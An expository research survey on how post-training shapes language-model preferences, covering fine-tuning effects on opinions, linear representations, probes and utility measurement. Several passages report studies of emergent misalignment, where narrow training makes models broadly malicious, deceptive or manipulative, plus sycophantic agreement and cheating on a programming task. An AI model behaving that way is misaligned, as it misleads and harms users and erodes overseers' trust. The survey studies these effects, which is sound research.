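The opinions changed early, during supervised fine-tuning. One dataset, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. After training on it, the 3-billion-parameter Llama was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration, and this shift happened in the first 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and replies, became 15 points more supportive. Although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions,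 the shifts resembled the data, since 72.3% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

Preference optimisation on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is fair for DPO, whose largest shift on the three topics they tabulate was 13 points, but less fair for SimPO, a variant without a reference model, which raised support on climate change by 27 points. They suspected that the effect was small because the preferred and rejected replies in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style. So they generated pairs of replies with opposite stances for 9,453 prompts. When the preferred replies supported immigration, DPO increased the small Llama's support by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method with a reward model, left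 it unchanged, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers gave the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions. The fine-tuned and released versions were very similar in how often they refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones, cheated on a programming task or made the wrong decision in a dilemma. The researchers warn against extending this result to other model families. The tests also measure behavior rather than preferences between outcomes.

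Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, only the same penalty as pre-training, applied to example replies. If it sets most of an assistant's values, as these findings suggest, then fixing a single speaker matters more than scoring replies with a single number. Reward training could still have an indirect influence, because developers often take their examples from older assistants that went through it, such as GPT-3.5.

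### Opinions that the training covered, and opinions it did not

Liu and colleagues studied how far training on some opinions spreads to others. They took survey questions that the majorities of two American groups answer differently, with 200 questions for groups divided by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. For each attribute, they set some questions aside and wrote 25 rewordings of each of the rest. They then built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

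Liu and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, in five ways: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. (GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards for several of the model's answers to the same question.) They scored each finished model by the share of its answers that matched one group rather than the other, ignoring answers that matched neither.

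On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data, by an average of 6 to 14 points for education, depending on the model. On held-out questions, the answers leaned the same way but were 12 to 18 points less lopsided than the training data, and making the data more extreme than 70–30 added little. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration on covered questions but didn't remove the lean.

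Post-training can therefore give a model opinions it did not show before, as this view requires. The spread to new questions is harder to explain by post-training alone. If the models had stored each opinion separately, training on one set of questions would not have changed their answers to others. The training examples did not include answers to the new questions, so the link between the opinions most likely came from what the base model already knew about which opinions go together, for instance among Democrats.

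The order of training also had lasting effects. Liu and colleagues gave 11 copies of Llama different party leanings and tried to undo them. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to an even split. DPO on balanced data changed their leanings little, and undoing the strongest leanings took a clear majority of opposing answers. Even models with the same final leaning could differ in how firmly they held it. When prompted to ignore earlier instructions and give the other side's answer, models that had leaned Democratic from the first stage switched on 14% of questions, compared with 39% for those that had started out neutral.

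Preferences can pass between models through training examples that contain no opinions. In a further experiment, Llama models with opposite leanings answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. Smaller models trained on the answers to any one of these sets picked up their teacher's leaning. Gemma-3-27B learned in post-training to match the outputs of a larger assistant, so it may have acquired some of its preferences this way. Those preferences would then originate in the larger assistant's training. This kind of transfer might also help explain why removing the examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait, a problem described in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*.

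### The same base model with different post-training

Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the leanings of the networks they start from. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) makes the reverse comparison, holding the base model fixed and varying the post-training. It compares Meta's Llama 3.1 70B assistant with Hermes 3, which Nous Research trained from the same base. Across 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown or losing its memory between conversations, the two models' preferences correlated at only 0.05.

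Only 37.1% of the answers from Hermes were in a form that Hung could score, and that much noise would pull almost any correlation towards zero. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that post-training decides nearly everything about these preferences.

Post-training also does not push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on conflicts between what a person wants and what their culture expects. Post-training moved Llama furthest towards allowing the personal preference and moved Qwen slightly in that direction, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following the culture. If post-training makes the utilities of large assistants converge, it must do so on other questions.

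### From one reward to one direction

A reward model contains a single reward direction because its last layer is a weighted sum of activations, just like a linear probe. The earlier layers may represent only the separate qualities that go into the reward. For example, a network could represent clarity, politeness and harm separately and compute the reward as 2 × clarity + 1 × politeness − 3 × harm. A probe trained to predict the reward would find the direction (2, 1, −3) and make no errors, even though nothing before the last layer combines the three.

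*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in a reward model with 7 billion parameters, separate features lowered the reward for "I don't know" and for web addresses, and others raised it when the text included a thank-you and "No problem!". Removing the relevant features usually narrowed the gap in reward between two replies without closing it, so other features must also have contributed.

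The assistant is a different network and has no reward layer. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue that DPO works by shifting its activations along one direction. Their argument starts from the output layer, which holds a vector for every token. If h is the final activation, and e1 and e2 are the vectors for two candidate tokens, then

log P(token 1) − log P(token 2) = h · (e1 − e2)

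The most direct way to favour the first token is to push h along e1 − e2. Raina and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and averaged this direction over the dataset. Subtracting the average from the trained model's activations almost restored the original model's behaviour. In the upper layers, the change that training made to the activations was close to a shift along one direction.

As *MetaSteer* (2026) makes explicit, the identity holds for one pair of tokens at a time, so the direction from "Sorry" to "Sure" may differ from the direction from "perhaps" to "yes". The pairs share a direction only if they have a lot in common. Preference data that repeatedly reward a few features could produce a shared direction, which would link simple data to a simple internal change. But this direction acts where the model is choosing its next word, whereas Gilg and colleagues read the preference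 vector in Gemma before the reply began.

Other studies find a change that is simple but has more than one dimension. Chaudhury (2025, *Alignment is Localized*) copied activations from the post-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B into its base version, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of replies people preferred relative to those they rejected. Four components of one middle layer's activations reproduced nearly all of the effect, but the study used only 80 pairs of replies and one small model.

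*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that the neurons most associated with toxic text accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across four large groups of neurons, and how each group changed depended on its orientation relative to a single toxicity direction. Post-training can therefore change a large number of neurons and still have an effect that one direction largely describes.

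Such a direction may also exist before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why assistants accept a user's wrong answer, and compares a finished model with its base version. The attention heads involved, which carry information from one token to another, already had this effect in the base model. The ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in the finished model (0.116) as in the base model (0.051). Post-training also added a stable convention, absent from the base model, that "I" in the prompt means the user and "you" means the model.

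## The view that large networks settle on simple structure

Gemma-3-27B has about 27 billion parameters. This number sets only an upper limit on how complicated a learned preference can be, and the preference may be far simpler than that.

A modern chess engine passes the position through a neural network with millions of parameters, which returns a single score. A score of +1.3, for example, means that White is ahead by a bit more than a pawn. The network has to account for pinned knights, exposed kings and pawns about to promote, so the computation is complicated. But its output is simple because the engine only has to choose between moves, which it can do by comparing their scores.

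Something similar is true of a language model that chooses between two tasks. To rate a request for a forged contract, it first has to recognize the request, whether it is in Portuguese, badly spelled or disguised as a scene in a play. This recognition presumably occupies far more of the network than the rating does, and the model needs it to predict text anyway. Reading off the preference at the end takes very few weights. The probe that Gilg and colleagues fitted to Gemma has 5,376, or about 11 kilobytes at two bytes each, while the network takes up about 55 gigabytes.

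Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the distinction exact in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how short the program can be if it may use a trained model's weights. With access to the weights, programs of 151 kilobytes or less performed strongly on some of their tests, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so these figures are upper bounds. They did not test preferences, but by the same reasoning, a scale of good and bad might take gigabytes to write from scratch and a few kilobytes if the network is already available.

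A complicated rule can also produce a single number. A chess engine could in principle store a separate exception for every pawn structure and still output one score. So the view still needs an explanation of why ratings on unrelated topics would go through the same pathway in the network.

### Why concepts tend to become directions

The usual starting point is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Some of the examples below show that the strong version is false. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak version should be called a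 hypothesis, because it is so easy to satisfy.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "linear". It can mean that the steps between paired words, such as "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman", are all parallel; that a linear probe can measure the concept; or that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone. The paper proves that the three are connected under certain conditions, but a probe can still mislead. If the French text in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly detect whether a text is about men. A probe for preference could likewise pick up other concepts that correlate with preference.

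Part of the reason for parallel steps lies in the output-layer formula that Raina and colleagues used, in which the log-odds between two tokens equal h · (e1 − e2). Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, build on this formula. Take contexts that leave open whether the next word will be favourable, such as "The soup was" and "The film was". Suppose that in all of them a favourable word is twice as likely as its unfavourable counterpart. Then for every such activation h,

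h · (e_delicious − e_disgusting) = h · (e_brilliant − e_dreadful) = ln 2

If two vectors have the same dot product with every one of these activations, they are the same within the space that the activations span. In that space, the step from "disgusting" to "delicious" is the same as the step from "dreadful" to "brilliant", so the model has a direction for favourable words.

Real odds are less constant, because people write more favourably about some subjects than others. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce the penalty. Some contexts, such as "I loved it. It was" and "I hated it. It was", make clear whether a favourable or unfavourable word should follow. Training has to make each step from an unfavourable word to a favourable one score high on the first context's activation and low on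 the second's. Gradient descent adjusts every step by a combination of these same two activations, so all the steps turn towards the direction that separates the activations by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two steps approaches 1, provided the activations stay fixed while the token vectors change. In a real model both change together, but in their simulations linear structure appeared even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random.

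This argument does not require a large network. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes a theorem stating that, under specific conditions, linear properties hold either in all models that assign the same probabilities to text or in none. Linearity would then follow from what a model predicts, regardless of its size. Lee and colleagues list a direction for the sentiment of film reviews even in the smallest version of GPT-2.

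The proofs also cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, while the effects of sentiment directions peak in the middle of the network. A less formal argument for the middle layers is that a neuron typically starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature stored along a direction in one step but would need more steps to recover one stored any other way.

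How closely the directions line up in practice is a matter of degree. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a simplified network that learns two features, such as shape and colour, and they ask whether the step from circle to square is the same for red things as for blue ones. They solve for the cosine between the two steps at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(νx νy)) / (1 + √(νx νy))

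Here νx measures how strongly the two features interact in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and νy measures the same for the outputs the network must learn. If both are 0.25, α is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. If either is zero, the steps are exactly parallel. For preference, the formula suggests that a network will share one scale between recipes and legal requests to the extent that "better" has the same consequences in both. Deeper networks align the steps more closely in this theory, but the non-linear part of each layer weakens the alignment, an effect that Yang and colleagues also found in Google's Gemma 4. In realistic settings the alignment is rarely perfect.

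Whether a concept looks linear can also depend on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues recount work on a small network trained on Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Similarly, a model that plays many characters might represent "good for the current speaker" along a direction without representing "good" in an absolute sense at all.

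### Room for an enormous number of directions

A high-dimensional space has room for enormously more directions at nearly right angles to each other than at exact right angles. Gemma's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so it can hold only 5,376 exactly perpendicular directions, which seem too few for everything a language model has to represent. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is one such coordinate, so its typical size is about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.014 in Gemma's residual stream.

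In *superposition*, a network stores more features than there are dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. This works as long as few features are active at once. For example, 50 other features might be active at strength 1, each with a cosine of magnitude 0.014 with the feature being read. If the signs are random, the errors partly cancel and the reading is off by about √50 × 0.014, or 0.1. If all the errors had the same sign, it would be off by 0.7.

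Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that even in the worst case, a layer can hold m features and let linear probes recover all of them, with at most k active at a time, if its width is of the order of k² log m. Because this width grows with the logarithm of m, doubling it squares the number of features, for example from a million to a trillion. They also show that storing features along directions takes less width than making them readable by linear probes, since a more elaborate decoder would need a width of only about k log(m/k). A model could therefore hold some of its evaluations along directions that no linear probe can read accurately.

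This geometry makes a preference direction less surprising, because a concept doesn't need to be especially important to get its own direction. It also makes it less likely that the structure is simple because the network ran out of space. Gemma has enough dimensions to keep separate scales for recipes, contracts and poems, so if it uses one scale for all of them, a shortage of dimensions can't be the reason.

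The angles between directions need careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues note that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular, so a right angle between a preference direction and, for instance, a truth direction is no evidence that training separated the two. Park and colleagues show that stretching the space of activations and applying the opposite stretch to the token vectors changes the angles but none of the model's output probabilities. Jiang and colleagues reply that gradient descent still tends to make the ordinary angles meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

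### Small changes with large effects

Another kind of evidence is how little a trained network has to change to behave differently. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned language models while letting the parameters change only within a small random subspace. A task's *intrinsic dimension* is the number of dimensions in the smallest subspace that gives nearly the full benefit of fine-tuning. On one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, adjusting 200 numbers gave 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning, and larger pretrained models tended to need fewer.

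Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, made this practical in 2021. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + AB

A square matrix as wide as Gemma's residual stream has 5,376 × 5,376 parameters, about 28.9 million. At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so training adjusts only 2 × 5,376 = 10,752 numbers, 2,688 times fewer. At rank 8 it adjusts 86,016, or 0.3% of the matrix. A rank-1 update is also easy to interpret. For an input x, it adds A × (Bx), and since Bx is one number, the update always adds a multiple of A, in proportion to the input's component along B.

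In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the strongest existing components of each weight matrix, combines them in fixed random ways, and trains only the amount of each combination. Reinforcement learning on 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in all, raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some of that gain may come from answering in the expected format, because the paper also uses an earlier measurement of 88% for the untrained model. Across six mathematics tests, training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2. Larger models again needed smaller updates.

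Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with so few trainable parameters, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant, while a written example also makes the model learn incidental wording. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of an assistant's opinions, so the success of tiny updates in reinforcement learning on mathematics does not show that post-training installs values with only a few parameters.

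Sometimes the change amounts to adding one fixed vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors matched full reinforcement learning on mathematics for nearly all combinations of model and dataset, and low-rank adapters usually closed the remaining gap. The paper's explanation is that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. If so, success with one vector is evidence of what the model could already do.

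The experiment closest to preference is in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to always take the risky option, or always the safe one, in invented scenarios that never labelled the options as risky or safe. The trained model could then identify its own attitude to risk. Training an adapter in a single layer was enough to produce this result. The adapter had rank 64, so it could have added many different vectors, but those it added lay almost along one line, even while the model processed an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. A single vector trained from scratch worked as well as the adapter. The tokens closest to the "safe" vector included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Japanese words for reduction, but also "clarinet".

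A learned disposition to choose can therefore be a shift along one direction with a recognizable meaning. But that direction may not be unique. On a different task in the same study, in which the model learned a hidden arithmetic function, repeated training runs produced vectors with low cosine similarity to each other, so quite different vectors can have much the same effect.

### General traits and narrow ones

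Training a model on insecure code makes it broadly malicious, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Marks and colleagues explained this by treating each example as evidence about the Assistant's character. The way networks learn offers a second, compatible explanation. Suppose every training example contains bad financial advice. The model could learn "give bad advice" or "give bad advice if the question is about money". Both fit the examples equally well, but only the second needs a condition that switches the behaviour on and off. Training puts little pressure on the model to learn that condition, because it doesn't improve the fit to any example.

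Several results fit this account. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment, and that it occurs in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. They then looked for the narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the rate to move the model away from its current solution. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data as well while behaving meaningfully better elsewhere. The search covered only one model and one dataset, and its failure does not rule out a narrow solution.

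Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the general trait before the harmful training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant identical replies after prompts describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random subspaces would. When Nadaf removed the subspace of these differences from the activations throughout the harmful training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding the subspace of these differences to the original assistant's activations produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

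The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so it does not show that the model would have learned the narrow lesson if the general one had been unavailable. The subspace for each subject had four dimensions, not one. Nadaf extracted it from a finished assistant, so the result does not show whether pre-training or post-training produced the subspace.

The form of the training text matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. The web documents that best matched the features were stories of villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on synthetic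 questions and answers with the same content did. A general trait may be easy to learn only when the examples show the Assistant displaying it.

Good traits can generalize in a similar way. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which training a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated ones. If preferences also generalize this way, developers who reward the Assistant for refusing to help with forgery and fraud would shift it along a broad scale that also covers requests they never considered.

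### A bias towards simple functions

The more general claim behind these cases is that training favours simple functions over complex ones that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this *simplicity bias*. A similar bias appears even when a trained model picks up a pattern from its prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes giving GPT-4 strings of bits with labels that fitted two rules: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three others. On new strings where the rules gave different labels, GPT-4 followed the simpler rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, it used that one.

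Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the data in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a solution is

cost = L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of bits that its imperfect predictions waste per example. Suppose one shared scale of good and bad takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.10 bits per example, while separate rules for each topic take 5,000 bits and waste 0.02. (These figures are invented.) With 10,000 examples the shared scale costs 2,000 bits and the separate rules 5,200. With 100,000 examples the costs are 11,000 and 7,000. The advantage changes hands at 50,000. Marty and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks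 added, and the networks changed which feature they relied on much as the theory predicted.

The formula poses a problem for the view that simplicity bias explains simple preferences. Gemma-3-27B trained on 14 trillion tokens, and with that much data even a small gain in prediction would outweigh the added complexity of a complicated set of rules. A shared scale should therefore survive pre-training only if it predicts human evaluations nearly as well as separate rules do, in which case the text partly explains the simple preferences. Preference datasets are far smaller, often tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so the pressure towards simplicity should be much stronger in post-training.

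*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that larger networks often favour simpler solutions even though they can express more complex ones, and that nobody has fully explained why. One possible explanation is the common practice of penalizing large weights during training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights as small as possible strongly favours functions that a short program can compute.

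The most serious objection concerns what "simple" means. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the complexity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, and that no known theorem connects simplicity in this sense to good predictions. It argues that calling the bias "Occam's razor" hides a substantive assumption about which solutions are good. The choice of description language matters a great deal for preferences. "Avoid harm" is a short instruction for a network that already represents harm, but a very long one for a network with random weights. If post-training can easily adjust a general scale of good and bad, that is probably because pre-training on human writing had already made the scale simple to describe.

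### What simplicity leaves unexplained

If large networks generally settle on simple structure, they should represent many concepts simply, including preferences, and this prediction holds up well. Lee and colleagues list directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. Kim, Evans and Schein, in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had three chat models write in the voices of American lawmakers, and found that linear probes on the models' activations predicted each lawmaker's position on a standard liberal–conservative scale. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets the models imitated, and adjusting the activations moved the models' text to the left or right. This political representation is as simple as a preference direction and also influences behaviour, but it describes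 whichever person the model is imitating, not how the model would rank its own choices.

The prediction would apply equally to a network with repellent tastes. If a network were trained on the literature of a species that prized forgery and dreaded comic stories, all the arguments about margins, superposition and short descriptions would still apply, and the network would probably have a simple preference direction with forgery at the top. The order of the items on the scale must therefore come from the data.

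Language models also represent some concepts as shapes other than lines. According to studies that Lee and colleagues collect, models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, and the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* describes categories as polytopes, solid shapes with a corner for each member. The shape often suits the concept. The days of the week form a loop, with Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday, so representing them takes at least two numbers per day. One number per option is enough to represent a ranking without cycles, but that doesn't establish whether models use one preference direction or several.

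Researchers have found no linear representation for some relations. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B by Merullo and colleagues, who found linear representations for pairs that often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. If frequency determines which concepts become directions, good and bad are strong candidates, since people evaluate things in almost everything they write.

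## The view that the simplicity comes from the measurement

Someone looking for a flat might weigh the rent, the light, the noise and the journey to work. If she compares every pair among twenty flats and her choices never form a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, one number per flat is enough to reproduce all her choices. Each flat's number can be how many of the others she would choose it over. This works for anyone who can decide between every pair on a list without cycles, however many considerations go into each decision.

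A sceptic can therefore accept that large models choose consistently and still deny that their preferences are simple. On this view, a single scale is just a way to write down consistent choices, and a linear probe can only return a single direction. The preferences might still depend on hundreds of unrelated considerations.

### What the procedure returns for any chooser

The usual procedure gives a result at every step, whether or not the model has a preference. The forced choice that Mazeika and colleagues used makes even a model with no preference pick an option. If such a model chooses at random in each of the ten pairs among five options, some options will win more often than others in about 98% of cases, and a utility model will produce a ranking from these chance differences.

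A probe can also fit arbitrary utilities. For example, if two outcomes have activations (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and are assigned the arbitrary utilities 5 and −3, the weights (5, 0, −3) reproduce both utilities exactly, as do infinitely many other weights. The fit has one equation per outcome and one unknown per dimension, so when the dimensions outnumber the outcomes, a perfect fit is no evidence that the model represents the utilities.

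Gilg and colleagues tested their probe on held-out tasks because a probe fitted to noise would do no better than chance on them. Held-out scores can still slightly overstate a probe's accuracy. Mazeika and colleagues report each model's highest test accuracy across layers, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. Choosing the layer on separate data would avoid this.

### Control tasks for probes

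A probe can also pass a held-out test by detecting something other than the property it is meant to measure. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how easily this happens. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. A linear probe labeled 97.2% of the words in new sentences correctly.

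They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. The labels in this *control task* have nothing to do with grammar, yet a linear probe still predicted them with 71.2% accuracy on new sentences, because it had learned which label went with each word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its *selectivity*, which here was 26 points. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

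Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Some of the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from how easily a probe can identify words there.

A preference probe could take the corresponding shortcut by recognising the kind of task. Researchers could test for this by giving each kind (forgeries, limericks, integrals) a random utility and training a probe to predict it for new tasks of the same kinds. If the probe did nearly as well as it does with the real utilities, its success with the real ones would show only that the activations distinguish kinds of task. The next section describes a related check that uses a separate text encoder.

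*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best strategy for the random task is pure memorisation, unlike in real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probe read a random network instead of a trained one, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Both objections are to one design, and some control is still necessary. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. It adds that a probe's failure is also weak evidence, because the property may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot read, or at another point in the network.

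### Utilities that every language model has

The sceptical view also has some mathematics on its side. A language model's last step converts its logits into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding τ times an independent random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The random numbers must follow the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. Economists call this a *random-utility model*. It is closely related to the Thurstonian model, with logits as the utilities.

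Suppose the logits for "A" and "B" are 2.0 and 1.2, and all other tokens are negligible. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "A" with probability σ(0.8), or 0.69. At 0.5 the probability is σ(1.6), or 0.83, and at 2 it is σ(0.4), or 0.60. The utilities are the same in all three cases, and only the noise changes.

The equivalence holds for every language model that samples in this way, even one with random weights. It also holds for every prompt, so a model that is more likely to continue a recipe with "salt" than with "gravel" has a higher utility for salt in this sense. It is therefore not a discovery that a model has utilities over its possible answers. The absence of cycles within a single prompt isn't one either, because ranking answers by their logits can't produce a cycle.

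Only experiments can show whether the logit for "A" reflects the option printed beside that letter, and whether the differences in utility between the same options stay the same from one prompt to the next. The softmax does not prevent a model from preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x when researchers compare each pair in a separate prompt.

Buchanan and Foster tested this with 12 models and imaginary investments, each with a stated expected return and a standard deviation as its risk. All 12 models favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk whenever the test offered one. In 11 of the models, at least 95% of the triples that could test for consistency across separate prompts passed, compared with 86% in Claude 4.5 Haiku. In the seven open models, a formula that increases with return and decreases with risk explained 89–98% of the variation in the differences between logits.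 However, the prompts gave only two numbers for each investment, so there was little for a complicated preference to depend on.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that should not matter. When A and B were the same investment, nine of the 12 models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster also added a third investment that was worse than both of the others. This should not change the odds between the original two, and they scored each model from 0 to 1 on how little those odds changed. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, which means its odds changed by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B did best, at 0.920, or a factor of about 1.2. Part of this gap probably reflects how decisive the models are. Gemma's logits responded about 38 times as strongly to differences in value as Llama's, so a proportionally equal disturbance would change its odds far more.

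Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. This is a problem for fitted utilities, which are meant to capture how far apart the options are as well as their ranking. Some of the consistency also comes from the researchers' method. Like Mazeika and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of the options in most of their tests, and a model with a bias towards one position looks more coherent after averaging than on any single prompt.

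### When the format changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the format of a question changes the values researchers measure. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answers or asked for the answer's full text instead of its number. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

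They also had the models judge pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly for three of the six pairs of values, and changing the number of points on the rating scale did so for five. But the two versions of each letter were supposed to have the same content and length, so the models probably had only weak preferences between them, which a small disturbance can reverse.

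Khan and colleagues challenge forced choice most directly by retesting, for 11 countries, the earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced format largely created the ranking. But GPT-4o may have learned that equality is the proper answer and give it whenever it can. The forced choice would then reveal a leaning that the neutral option hides. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also concerned the value of human lives, where an assistant has unusually strong reasons to be neutral, and did not test whether GPT-4o would be equally neutral between a kayak and an asteroid strike. The result casts doubt on the exchange rates between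 nationalities, but it is much weaker evidence against the rest of the scale.

Another experiment required models to be neutral, rather than only permitting it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user wrote that a group of friends in Los Angeles couldn't agree on plans for the next day, and asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's rating of an activity had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked that activity, which we would not expect if the ratings were a by-product of asking for a rating.

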